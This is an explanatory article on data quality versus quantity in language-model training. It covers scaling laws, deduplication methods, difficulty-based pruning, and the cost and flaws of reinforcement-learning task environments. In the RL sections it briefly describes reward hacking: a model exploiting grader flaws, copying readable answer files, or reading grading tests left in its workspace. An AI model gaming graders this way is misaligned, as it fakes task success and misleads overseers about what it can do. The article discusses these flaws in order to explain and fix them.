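# Data quality and data quantity in language model training, and what they imply for reinforcement learning environments

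## How pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use data

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until those probabilities fit a body of data. Model builders can put their effort into gathering more data or into improving its quality. For ordinary text, years of experiments help them choose. There is less evidence for the newer kind of training, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts, and builders tend to apply the lessons learned on text. How far those lessons apply depends largely on how flaws in the data affect the model, which varies with the stage of training.

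### One question at three stages

Suppose a beginner wants to remove the repeated items from a list in Python, the programming language, while keeping the rest in order.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token over a very large text corpus. In that corpus, this question appears on a web page with a few answers, some comments and probably a cookie notice. One of the answers is wrong because it converts the list to a set, a Python type that drops repeats but does not keep the order. Training treats all of this text alike, so the model gets better at predicting the wrong answer and the cookie notice as well as the good answers.

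In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the question is a prompt paired with one worked answer, written by a person or another model. The model still predicts tokens, but usually only the answer's tokens count toward the update. For instance, the training code in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) masks the user's message so that its tokens don't count. Practitioners call this stage instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with good responses.

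In reinforcement learning (RL), the model is given a task with no worked answer to copy, such as writing a function that removes duplicates from a list. The model makes several attempts, say eight, and a program runs each one against unit tests, which are small checks such as whether [3, 1, 3, 2] becomes [3, 1, 2]. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An update then makes the behaviour in the passing attempts more likely, and the process repeats. Whatever assigns the reward is called the grader, which can be a program, an answer key or another model. When a rule, a test or an answer key decides the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

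Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text and about 2.3 million SFT examples for the reasoning version, which then went through preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse responses) and RLVR. For the previous generation, OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text, 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference examples and 29,900 RL examples. The RL figure somewhat understates how much text is used in training, because each example is only a prompt with a way of checking the response, and the model writes new text for it every time it comes up.

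### Fixed targets and self-made data

Pretraining and SFT both minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a text x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, from a dataset D, and a model with parameters θ, it is

`L(θ) = −E[x from D] Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)`

The pretraining loss takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, sums these values over the text, and averages the sums over the dataset. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. SFT uses the same formula, except that the sum covers only the response tokens and the model also conditions on the prompt.

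Suppose that nine in ten web answers to the list question are right and one in ten wrongly uses the set. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 nats on that choice. Lowering that probability to 0.01 raises the average loss to about 0.47 nats. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so the model tends to reproduce a flaw about as often as it appears in the data.

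RL maximises an expected reward instead. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write it as

`U(π) = E[x from D, y from π] ( r(x, y)/c − KL(π ‖ π₀) )`

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's attempt, r is the grader's reward, and π is the model, treated as a distribution over attempts. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far π has moved from a reference π₀, which is typically the model after SFT. A larger constant c gives the reward less relative weight and keeps the model closer to π₀.

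In the cross-entropy loss, the text x is fixed before training begins. In the expected reward, the dataset supplies only the prompt and the model writes y, so the training data changes as the model changes. For example, the answer key to the list question might be wrong and reward only the set-based answer, which the model gives in one attempt in ten at first. Each update then makes that answer more common, so the next batch contains more of it, and this can continue until nearly all attempts use the set, with only the KL term limiting the change. A model can learn reward hacking in the same way, getting a high reward through a flaw in the grader or environment instead of doing the task.

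A toy experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how much the data a model generates for itself depends on its starting point. They rewarded a response only if it contained one exact film quotation. Beforehand, they fine-tuned some copies of a model to produce the quotation often and others to produce it almost never. The first group learned quickly, but the second learned nothing because none of their attempts contained the quotation, so none earned a reward. An unmodified model that produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned the task after some 40 training steps without progress. Another that started at about 0.5% never did, though it was also smaller, which makes the comparison less clear. Giving partial credit for near misses can avoid this problem, because the model can then learn from its attempts before the first full success.

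Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, report that SFT can use a single good trajectory (a record of one successful attempt), whereas RL needs several attempts with different outcomes. RL's signal is also much sparser than pretraining's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model learns from every token in pretraining, while in RL on machine-checkable tasks the result may arrive only after thousands or even millions of tokens.

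Unit tests can also filter data for SFT. For part of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data, Ettinger and colleagues had another model write up to 16 responses to each Python prompt, then used test cases to filter them for correctness. A weak test lets some bad answers into the dataset. But the responses are written before the Olmo model trains on them, so the model can't search for more bad answers that pass the test.

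### What an RL task is made of

An RL environment is the setting in which the model acts during training, including its tasks, tools and grader. Barber and Denain use the term slightly differently. They define the environment as the set of possible actions and whatever determines their effects, and a task as a prompt plus a grader. One of their examples is a software repository at a particular point in its history, where the task is to fix a bug and the grader runs the tests. Another is an imitation of a holiday-rental website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates and the grader checks the answer. An imitation spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while coding environments more often have just one.

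Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, explains why tasks are so much scarcer than text by breaking a task into a world, an intent, a set of tools and a grader. People have put trillions of words on the web for their own reasons, but they rarely left behind a complete situation that a computer can reset and replay. Software is the big exception, because programmers keep old versions, write down what they want changed and write tests. Even in software, most of the raw material can't be turned into tasks. SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks, began with over 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 of them had been accepted, were linked to a written issue and came with a change to the tests. About 80% of those would not run properly when the old version of the software was rebuilt. That left 2,294 tasks, or roughly one for every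 40 pull requests.

### Why ten times the data buys so little

The case for quantity rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas for how loss or error falls as data, model size or compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. For large models with limited data they found

`L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095`

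where D is now the number of training tokens and D_c is a fitted constant. The exponent is the number to remember. Ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.80. A hundred times multiplies it by about 0.65, and halving it would take some 1,500 times the data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, read the same curves as a fall from about 3.4 to 2.8 nats for a tenfold increase, and they add that a small drop in nats can still mean a large improvement on practical tasks.

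The exponent can differ from one fit to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the more general form, L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where C is data, model size or compute and L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below however large C gets. It treats any such curve as a local fit. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from measurable properties of the text, such as how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) puts the resulting prediction at 0.14 to 0.19, compared with 0.095 in the 2020 formula, but returns diminish quickly at any of these values. Part of the gap between the exponents may come from how the curve is fitted, because the 2020 formula has no floor and subtracting one makes the curve steeper.

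Sorscher and colleagues take the slow curve as a hint that much of the data is redundant. In a simple learner they can analyse exactly, each additional random example adds less new information than the one before. Similarly, the thousandth page about Python lists mostly repeats the other 999. If redundancy is why the curve is slow, choosing informative examples in advance should make the model improve faster with each added example. Much work on data quality rests on this hope.

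### Four kinds of low quality

"Quality" has no fixed meaning for training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) explains that every selection method contains a utility function, which turns a piece of data into a number (how much it resembles a Wikipedia article, for instance), and a rule for using that number. The goal of selection changes with the training stage, so a document can be good data for one purpose and poor data for another.

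| Kind | The trouble with it | In text | In an RL task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | It repeats what is known | The same forum answer on forty copycat sites | The list problem again with new variable names |
| Uninformative | It teaches little | A cookie notice | A problem that every attempt solves, or none |
| Wrong | It teaches something false | The set-based answer with a confident explanation | A test that expects the wrong output, so that correct code fails |
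| Exploitable | It pays reward for the wrong behaviour | A page full of keywords that a ranking or filter scores highly | A file of expected answers that the model can open and copy |

The text entry in the last row is only a loose parallel, since imitation involves no reward. The nearest equivalent is spam, and Hall notes that a large fraction of the web is junk meant to fool Google's crawler. But a model trained on a spam page only picks up the style of text someone else wrote to exploit the crawler, whereas in RL the model itself learns to exploit the reward.

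The RL entries are all realistic. In July 2026 Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* described a collection of about 365,000 openly available tasks and the company's attempts to clean parts of it. The basic check is that the known correct fix must pass the tests and the unmodified software must fail them. This check cut one dataset, Multi-SWE, from 4,703 tasks to 2,232, but removed only 56 of the 4,578 tasks in another, R2E-Gym. Some tasks had broken software images, so even the known fix could not pass, and others gave full marks to a model that had changed nothing.

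R2E-Gym also came with its grading tests in a folder that the model could read during an attempt, which the two-part check does not detect. The check also misses tests that require one particular wording of an error message, because the original fix uses that wording. An equally good fix with different wording fails. Prime Intellect calls this a false negative (correct work that gets no reward), as opposed to a false positive (a reward for a task the model has not really done).

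### More tasks or better ones

These questions now matter in practice because each RL task costs money. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that a faithful imitation of a complex product such as the office chat program Slack can cost up to about $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Their interviewees said that maintaining quality while scaling was a main bottleneck.

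Builders of RL environments draw different lessons from pretraining. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) note that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gained broad abilities from scale, and they expect RL to do the same once it has thousands of diverse environments. They estimate that this will require tasks that would take people roughly 10,000 years to do. Two months later, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), they predicted that labs would favour quality over quantity because poor tasks waste the expensive computing power spent on them.

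The two positions are compatible if there is enough money, but they conflict at a fixed budget, as Erdil and colleagues say. Neither essay reports a training experiment, and the authors' company sells environments, so it stands to gain from both conclusions. The argument also circulates outside the companies that sell environments. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, whose title suggests skepticism, describes the claim that RL runs have disappointed because the environments were bad and that good ones would improve performance substantially.

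Lessons from pretraining are an awkward fit for reinforcement learning environments. Builders of text corpora mostly filter material that other people made for free, whereas Hall compares turning software repositories into tasks to manufacturing. Discarding nine in ten web pages may therefore be a bargain, while an environment builder who discards nine in ten tasks has usually paid for all of them.

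## Removing duplicate text from pretraining corpora

Deleting copies seems to be the safest way to shrink a pretraining corpus, because a second copy of a page adds no information. Copies are common on the web, where one agency story appears on dozens of news sites and online shops fill in the same template for thousands of products. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open corpora, also refetches many of the same pages in each new crawl. It is harder to decide what counts as a copy, which could mean an identical page, a page that shares one paragraph with another, a page with only the names changed, or a page that makes the same point in different words.

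### Shared passages

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) examined four English datasets. The largest, C4, contained 360 million web documents. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence advertising wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times.

Their first method finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs in two documents and removes it from one of them. A data structure called a suffix array makes the search fast. The program joins all the documents into one long sequence, lists every suffix (the text from some position to the end), and sorts the list alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The string "ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the two suffixes that begin with it are next to each other in the list. Sorting groups any repeated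 passage this way, so the program can find every repeat by comparing each entry with the next in a single pass. Lee and colleagues built the array for the 350 gigabytes of C4 in under 12 hours on one 96-core machine.

They chose 50 tokens to be cautious. Matches shorter than ten tokens are common in unrelated text, but when they read through matches of 25 tokens, they found no accidental ones, so they doubled that length.

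### Near-duplicate documents

Exact matching misses a page generated from a template if a name or date interrupts the shared wording often enough. The second method therefore compares whole documents by their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words (here n is 5). The Jaccard index of two documents A and B is the number of different n-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

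`J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|`

Two short answers to the question about Python lists might be "To remove duplicates from a list in Python use dict.fromkeys" and "To remove duplicates from a list in Python use set". Each has ten words and therefore six 5-grams. The first five 5-grams are the same in both answers and the last differs, which makes seven distinct 5-grams and an index of 5/7, or about 0.71. If the answers differed only in the sixth word, with "tuple" in place of "list", they would share one of 11 distinct 5-grams, and the index would be about 0.09. In a 500-word page, changing one word alters at most five of the 496 5-grams and leaves the index at about 0.98. The measure therefore suits full pages better than single sentences.

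Computing the Jaccard index for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take far too long, so builders estimate it with a technique called MinHash. A hash function gives each n-gram a number that is effectively random but always the same for that n-gram, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Each distinct n-gram in two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents' minimums match only if both contain the n-gram that has it. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard index. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of minimums, called its signature.

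Lee and colleagues use 9,000 hash functions and split the results into 450 groups of 20. Two documents are a possible match if all 20 minimums agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

`P = 1 − (1 − J^20)^450`

That comes to 99.5% when J is 0.8, 30% when it is 0.7 and less than 0.05% when it is 0.5, so the program spends little time on documents that are not alike. For each possible match, it computes the actual Jaccard index. If this is above 0.8, it also computes the edit similarity. To do this, it divides the number of edits needed to turn one document into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracts the result from 1. Pairs with an edit similarity above 0.8 count as duplicates. The program links them into clusters and keeps one document from each. The two answers about lists have an edit similarity of 0.9 but fail the Jaccard test, so both would stay in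 the corpus.

Both methods are still in use. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first deleted identical documents, which takes little compute. They then used MinHash to reduce 12.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion, and finally used suffix arrays to find boilerplate that many pages share.

### Memorization and loss

Lee and colleagues found that about 3% of the documents in C4 and 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, were near-duplicates. Repeated passages of 50 tokens or more made up 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in RealNews. Most clusters of near-duplicates in C4 contained two documents, but one contained 250,933.

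They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on each deduplicated version, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one epoch (a full pass over the training data), 1.93% of the tokens from the model trained on the original C4 were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents cut this to 0.19%, and removing shared passages cut it to 0.14%. Deleting a few percent of the corpus prevented about nine-tenths of the copying, so most of the copied text had come from repeated passages.

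The effect on loss was much smaller. Lee and colleagues measured loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. On held-out C4 text with no duplicates, all the models scored about the same. The model trained on the original C4 did better only on held-out text that had copies in its training data, which reflects memorization more than skill. On Wikipedia articles, removing shared passages lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, whereas smaller models that differed only in their random seed varied by about 1. Overlap between training and test data can also inflate published results. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, had a perplexity of about 10 on test sentences with near-duplicates in its training data and about 24 on the others.

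Heavy repetition can also weaken a model more generally. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues repeated a small subset of the training examples many times. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, describe the result as a substantial loss of effective parameters, meaning the model performs like a smaller one. When repeated text made up 90% of the training data, test loss fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The loss peaked as the model began to memorize the repeated text, probably because memorizing took up capacity that would otherwise have gone to general patterns. At 50%, the loss only levelled off for a long stretch. Hernandez and colleagues expect somewhat less damage in practice, since large models usually train for longer than theirs did. They still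 advise caution with good sources such as Wikipedia and books, which developers often repeat on purpose.

### Copies across crawls

More deduplication does not always produce a better model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the AI company Hugging Face built the FineWeb corpus from Common Crawl. Hugging Face expected more deduplication to help, so it first ran MinHash over all 96 crawls together, starting with the newest and removing from each older crawl any text already kept from newer ones. This left only 4 trillion of roughly 36 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of these tokens was little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, another corpus made from Common Crawl.

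To find out why, they looked at a crawl from 2013. Deduplication had removed about 90% of it, because the same pages appeared in later crawls. They trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The removed text produced the better model, and the remaining text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and appear in many crawls, while spam often appears in only one. Keeping a single copy of every page then gives spam a larger share of the corpus.

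When the FineWeb team deduplicated each crawl separately, 20 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. The team suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

FineWeb-Edu is a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value. Hugging Face reported on the dataset's discussion page that deduplicating it across crawls left about 200 billion tokens and made a 1.8-billion-parameter model neither better nor worse. The classifier may have already removed most of the spam that deduplication would otherwise have made a larger share of the data.

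*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the corpus to more than 1,000 languages, uses the number of copies of a page as a clue to its quality. It deduplicated each language across all crawls but recorded how many copies of each page it found. In most of the languages checked, its quality filters rejected an unusually large share of both the pages with no copies and those with the most. It therefore repeated pages ten times if they came from the best range between these extremes, and included those from the worst ranges only once. This generally improved the models considerably, even in languages where deduplication alone had done little.

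### Different words, same meaning

Semantic duplicates are passages that have the same meaning but different wording, such as "use dict.fromkeys" and "build a dictionary from the items and read back its keys". Comparing n-grams cannot match these two. SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for semantic duplicates by comparing the passages' embeddings.

Albalak and colleagues describe how deduplication by meaning works on C4. A small language model with 125 million parameters first turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The K-means algorithm then groups the embeddings into clusters. Within each cluster, the program compares every pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a pair scores above a chosen threshold,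 the program drops one of the two documents.

*A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) notes that clustering saves time because the program doesn't have to search the whole corpus for each document's duplicates. A corpus of 100 million documents has about 5 quadrillion pairs. Sorting the documents into 10,000 equal clusters and comparing only within each cluster leaves about 500 billion pairs, one ten-thousandth as many, but the program then misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

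Deduplication can remove most of a corpus. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which trained a model for text about manufacturing, selected relevant documents from FineWeb and then removed about 80% of them with MinHash and SemDeDup. However, removing too much gave worse results in *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024), which found that SemDeDup worked best on LAION, a web collection of images with captions, when it kept 60% to 80% of the data.

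*D4* (2023), by Tirumala and colleagues, removes typical text as well as duplicates. After running MinHash and SemDeDup, it clusters the remaining documents again and drops those nearest the centre of each cluster, a technique that Sorscher and colleagues developed. The new clustering is needed because large groups of near-identical pages form their own clusters, which are no longer meaningful once SemDeDup has removed many of their pages. Results were significantly worse without this step. Albalak and colleagues report that combining the methods improved performance, but they caution that the evidence comes only from Common Crawl, which is unusually noisy.

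Semantic deduplication doesn't always help, even on Common Crawl text. Applying SemDeDup to a web corpus already put through rule-based filtering and near-duplicate removal lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on 22 tasks from 27.5 to 27.1, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. That small a drop could be due to chance, but the result shows no sign of a benefit.

### When a translation becomes a duplicate

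One possible reason is that a small model can't yet recognize when two differently worded texts mean the same thing. Kazdan and colleagues investigated this using gradients. A document's gradient describes how a small change in each parameter affects the loss on that document, and it determines which way training adjusts the parameters. If two documents' gradients point in the same direction, training on the second mostly repeats the adjustment from the first.

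One experiment used 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu and altered copies of each. Some copies were translations into Chinese, French or German. Others had about 5% of their words missing, about 5% of their characters swapped, or every other letter capitalised. For a range of models, the experiment measured the cosine similarity between each document's gradient and those of its copies, and compared it with the similarity between the gradients of unrelated English documents.

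In weaker models, several kinds of copy were no closer to the original than an unrelated document was, because the gradients mainly reflected surface features such as language or capitalization. In more capable models, the copies were consistently closer than an unrelated document. The same shift occurred as each model trained, and larger models reached it in fewer steps. Kazdan and colleagues did not test paraphrases in the same language, though a model should match these more easily than a translation into Chinese.

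Larger models also train on larger corpora, where semantic duplicates are more common. To see how quickly these accumulate, Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in the sample. Neighbours get closer as any sample grows, and up to about a million documents the average distance between them shrank according to a power law. Beyond 10 million, it shrank much faster. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models, the distance departed from the power law at about a tenth of the sample size, which suggests that such text is less varied.

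Their theory puts the two effects into one formula. Suppose that a corpus contains K distinct meanings, all equally common, and that a model trains on n documents drawn at random. Let ρ be the typical cosine similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, after subtracting what all documents have in common. It is near 0 if the model finds no connection between them and 1 if it treats them as identical. The n documents are then worth only

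`n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)`

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches K/ρ, a ceiling that more data can't raise unless it brings new meanings. The following figures assume that K is 10 million and use made-up values of ρ for a weaker and a stronger model.

| Documents used in training | Worth to the weaker model (ρ = 0.1) | Worth to the stronger model (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.99 million | 0.95 million |
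| 20 million | 16.7 million | 10 million |
| 100 million | 50 million | 16.7 million |
| 1 billion | 90.9 million | 19.6 million |
| No limit (K/ρ) | 100 million | 20 million |

At a million documents, duplicates hardly matter to either model. Going from 100 million to a billion gives the weaker model 82% more independent material but the stronger one only 18% more. The stronger model may still learn as much or more overall, since it may get far more out of each document. The formula also assumes that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients, but two pages about different Python functions have a lot in common.

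The evidence from training is less direct, because Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates and used exact repeats instead. Their models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and trained on documents drawn from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, with repeats allowed. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew quickly with model size. Testing a dataset on small models could therefore miss a problem that appears only in the full-sized run. Kazdan and colleagues could also estimate the variety of the data from nearest-neighbour similarity alone and predict the loss to within about 1% on average.

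However, these runs can't show whether semantic duplicates do more harm as models improve, because they used exact copies, which are duplicates for any model, even a weak one. The larger models also trained on more text and so repeated each document more often, which could explain much of the growing harm from duplicates.

### Why one threshold fails

SemDeDup's single threshold works only if a given similarity score means the same thing for every pair of documents. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CuraWeb* while building a 2-trillion-token English corpus at the Chinese technology company Meituan. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether pairs of documents in narrow bands of similarity were duplicates. Even among pairs scoring between 0.99 and 1.00, 37.5% were not real duplicates, and this rose to 85% between 0.90 and 0.92. The scores also depended on the embedding model. One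 of the four they tried was wrong about more than 40% of high-scoring pairs because its embeddings gave too much weight to the openings of documents.

A fixed similarity threshold is especially risky for technical writing, where documents share a specialised vocabulary. Two proofs about prime numbers can have very similar embeddings and still prove different things. The real duplicates that MinHash had missed were mainly template pages, such as tax calculators for different places, and later crawls of pages that had changed slightly. The template pages formed clusters of up to hundreds of thousands.

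Li and colleagues therefore replaced the threshold with a vote. Each similar document in the cluster adds points, from 8 for a similarity of at least 0.99 down to 2 for one between 0.90 and 0.92, and the program drops a document only if its total exceeds 10. It takes two near-identical documents, or six from the lowest band, to exceed that limit. The program therefore drops template pages, which have many similar documents, but keeps a technical article that has only one. The vote still makes many mistakes, though the rate of false matches fell from 37.5% to 28% in the highest band and from 85% to 44% in the lowest.

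In their tests with 3-billion-parameter models, leaving out semantic deduplication lowered benchmark scores. This contrasts with the 1-billion-parameter model that scored slightly worse after SemDeDup. Kazdan and colleagues' theory would predict a larger benefit for the larger model, but the gentler voting rule or the different corpus could equally explain the difference. Semantic deduplication also reduced the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics pages from 25.1% to 19.5%. Some of the removed pages were probably calculators and reference tables, but the error rates suggest that useful articles were removed too. Later stages that favoured informative documents raised the share to 33.6%.

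Better matching would still leave other bad data in place. A wrong answer to the list question will remain after deduplication if its wording and meaning are unusual enough. How much of the remaining text is redundant depends on the model being trained. Forty differently worded explanations of Python dictionaries may all help a model that has yet to connect them, while a stronger model may gain little after the first few.

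## Discarding examples by difficulty

Deduplication removes documents that repeat others, while pruning by difficulty also removes unique examples if a model would find them easy. Sorscher and colleagues, who had interpreted the slow scaling curves as a sign of redundancy, calculated how much this pruning could help in the best case. They analysed a very simple learner and then tested their predictions on images, so the results may or may not hold for language models.

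To see what is at stake, suppose that the error rate falls as P^−ν, where P is the number of training examples. Going from 3% to 2% then takes

`(3/2)^(1/ν)`

times as much data, which is ten times as much if ν is about 0.18. Going on to 1% takes about fifty times as much again. If the error instead fell exponentially, halving with every 100,000 examples, the first step would take some 58,000 more examples and the second another 100,000.

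### Learning from a teacher

A perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each of the N numbers in an input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. Sorscher and colleagues start with a teacher perceptron, whose random weights determine the correct label of every input. They then train a student perceptron to recover those weights from P labelled examples. If we picture each set of weights as an arrow, the student's error rate is the angle between the two arrows divided by 180 degrees, so an error rate of 3% corresponds to an angle of 5.4 degrees.

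An example's difficulty depends on its margin,

`m = J · (y x)`

where x is the input, y is its label (+1 or −1) and J is the weights of the perceptron that does the scoring. A small margin means that the example is close to the boundary between yes and no, which makes it hard.

In a simple example, each input is two numbers and the teacher uses only the first. The input (2, 0.5) has a margin of 2. A student gets it right unless its arrow is at least 76 degrees off, so the example provides little information. The input (0.1, −1.3) has a margin of 0.1, and a student gets it wrong if its arrow leans more than 4.4 degrees towards the second number. The second example is much more useful for a student that is already roughly right.

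The pruning procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe, which is another student, for a short time on the full dataset.
2. Use the probe's weights to compute the margin of every example.
3. Keep the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student from scratch on those examples until it stops improving.

### When hard examples help

The first prediction is that the best examples to keep depend on the initial amount of data relative to the number of weights. With plenty of data, keeping the hardest examples works much better than keeping a random selection of the same size. With little data, keeping the hardest works worse than random selection, and keeping the easiest works better. Easy examples show the rough direction of the teacher's arrow, which the student has to find before fine corrections help. A few examples close to the boundary give almost no information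 about that direction, and the student overfits to their other features.

The second prediction is that the rate at which the error falls depends on whether f shrinks as the dataset grows. If f stays fixed, the error drops exponentially at first but then returns to the same power law as for random data. This happens because the hardest 10%, for instance, always fill a band of the same width around the boundary, and once the student's boundary is accurate to well within that band, most examples in it have become easy. If f shrinks, the band narrows too, and the error can keep falling exponentially or even faster. Each additional example then continues to supply about 1 nat of information, whereas the information from a random example falls towards zero.

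This exponential decline is a function of the number of examples kept, not the number collected. A smaller f requires a larger pool to choose from, so pruning reduces training but not data collection.

The best case also assumes that the probe's weights match the teacher's exactly, which would make the probe itself a perfect model. Sorscher and colleagues therefore also analyzed probes whose weights differ from the teacher's by some angle. At 10 degrees, where the probe mislabels 5.6% of inputs, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Since f can't usefully shrink below the limit, the power law eventually applies again.

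### Tests on images

To test the predictions, Sorscher and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), SVHN (digits from house numbers) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories). For the first two, they measured difficulty with a score called EL2N, the average size of a network's error on an example early in training. For ImageNet, they used a memorization score, which measures how much more likely a network is to label an image correctly if that image was in its training data.

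Keeping hard examples helped when the initial dataset was large and hurt when it was small. Pruning larger datasets more heavily also made the error fall faster than a power law. On SVHN, this happened with a probe trained for 40 epochs, but with one trained for only four, the error still followed a power law. These departures from a power law are clear, but the range of dataset sizes was too small to establish an exponential law.

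The gains were larger for a model that had already been trained on a lot of data. An image model pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet did at least as well after fine-tuning on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on all of it.

Sorscher and colleagues also compared ten difficulty metrics on ImageNet, where the results fell far short of exponential scaling. The metrics often disagreed about which images were hard. Most beat random selection, but only a few matched training on the full dataset, and those needed about 80% of the images. All of them made rare categories rarer, which lowered accuracy until the researchers partly rebalanced the categories. Memorization was the best existing metric but takes a lot of computing power. The metric that *D4* later used, the distance from an embedding to the nearest cluster centre, takes less computing power and performed about as well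 until the researchers had removed 20% to 30% of the data. It needs no labels, so it could also help decide which images to label.

### Why scores fail at small keep fractions

Exponential scaling depends on keeping a very small fraction of the data, and Ayed and Hayou (2023) argue in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* that score-based pruning generally fails at such small fractions. A score-based method keeps only the examples on one side of a cutoff, so the model trains on a different distribution from the one it will face in use. More data can't correct this bias, because the method still discards everything on the other side of the cutoff. Random selection doesn't introduce this bias.

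One of Ayed and Hayou's simulations shows how badly keeping only hard examples can work when labels are noisy. In an area where most examples are labelled yes, the few labelled no produce the largest errors and so look hardest. Keeping only the hardest 20% left only noes in the mostly-yes area and only yeses in the mostly-no area. Text has a similar problem. A model that can already remove repeats from a Python list will assign a low probability to the wrong, set-based answer, so a rule that keeps hard examples may favour that answer.

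They prove two general results. The first applies to yes-or-no classification when the score takes the label into account and the model is flexible enough. In that case, if the fraction of examples kept is below some threshold, score-based pruning remains worse than random pruning even with unlimited data. The second result is that almost any score fails in this way on some data distribution.

Neither theorem specifies a keep fraction. The figure of about 30% comes from experiments, including those in the same paper as the theorems, which used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories). When less than about 30% of the data was kept, three scoring methods generally did worse than random selection, although one that estimates the distance to the boundary came close to matching it. These datasets have only 50,000 training images each, so part of the failure may be the harm that Sorscher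 and colleagues predict from keeping hard examples when data is scarce.

The disagreement is mostly about how often conditions favour pruning. When Ayed and Hayou simulated data with a linear rule and no noise, much like the perceptron setting, pruning beat the power law. With a nonlinear rule or noisy labels, pruning did poorly when only a small fraction of the data was kept.

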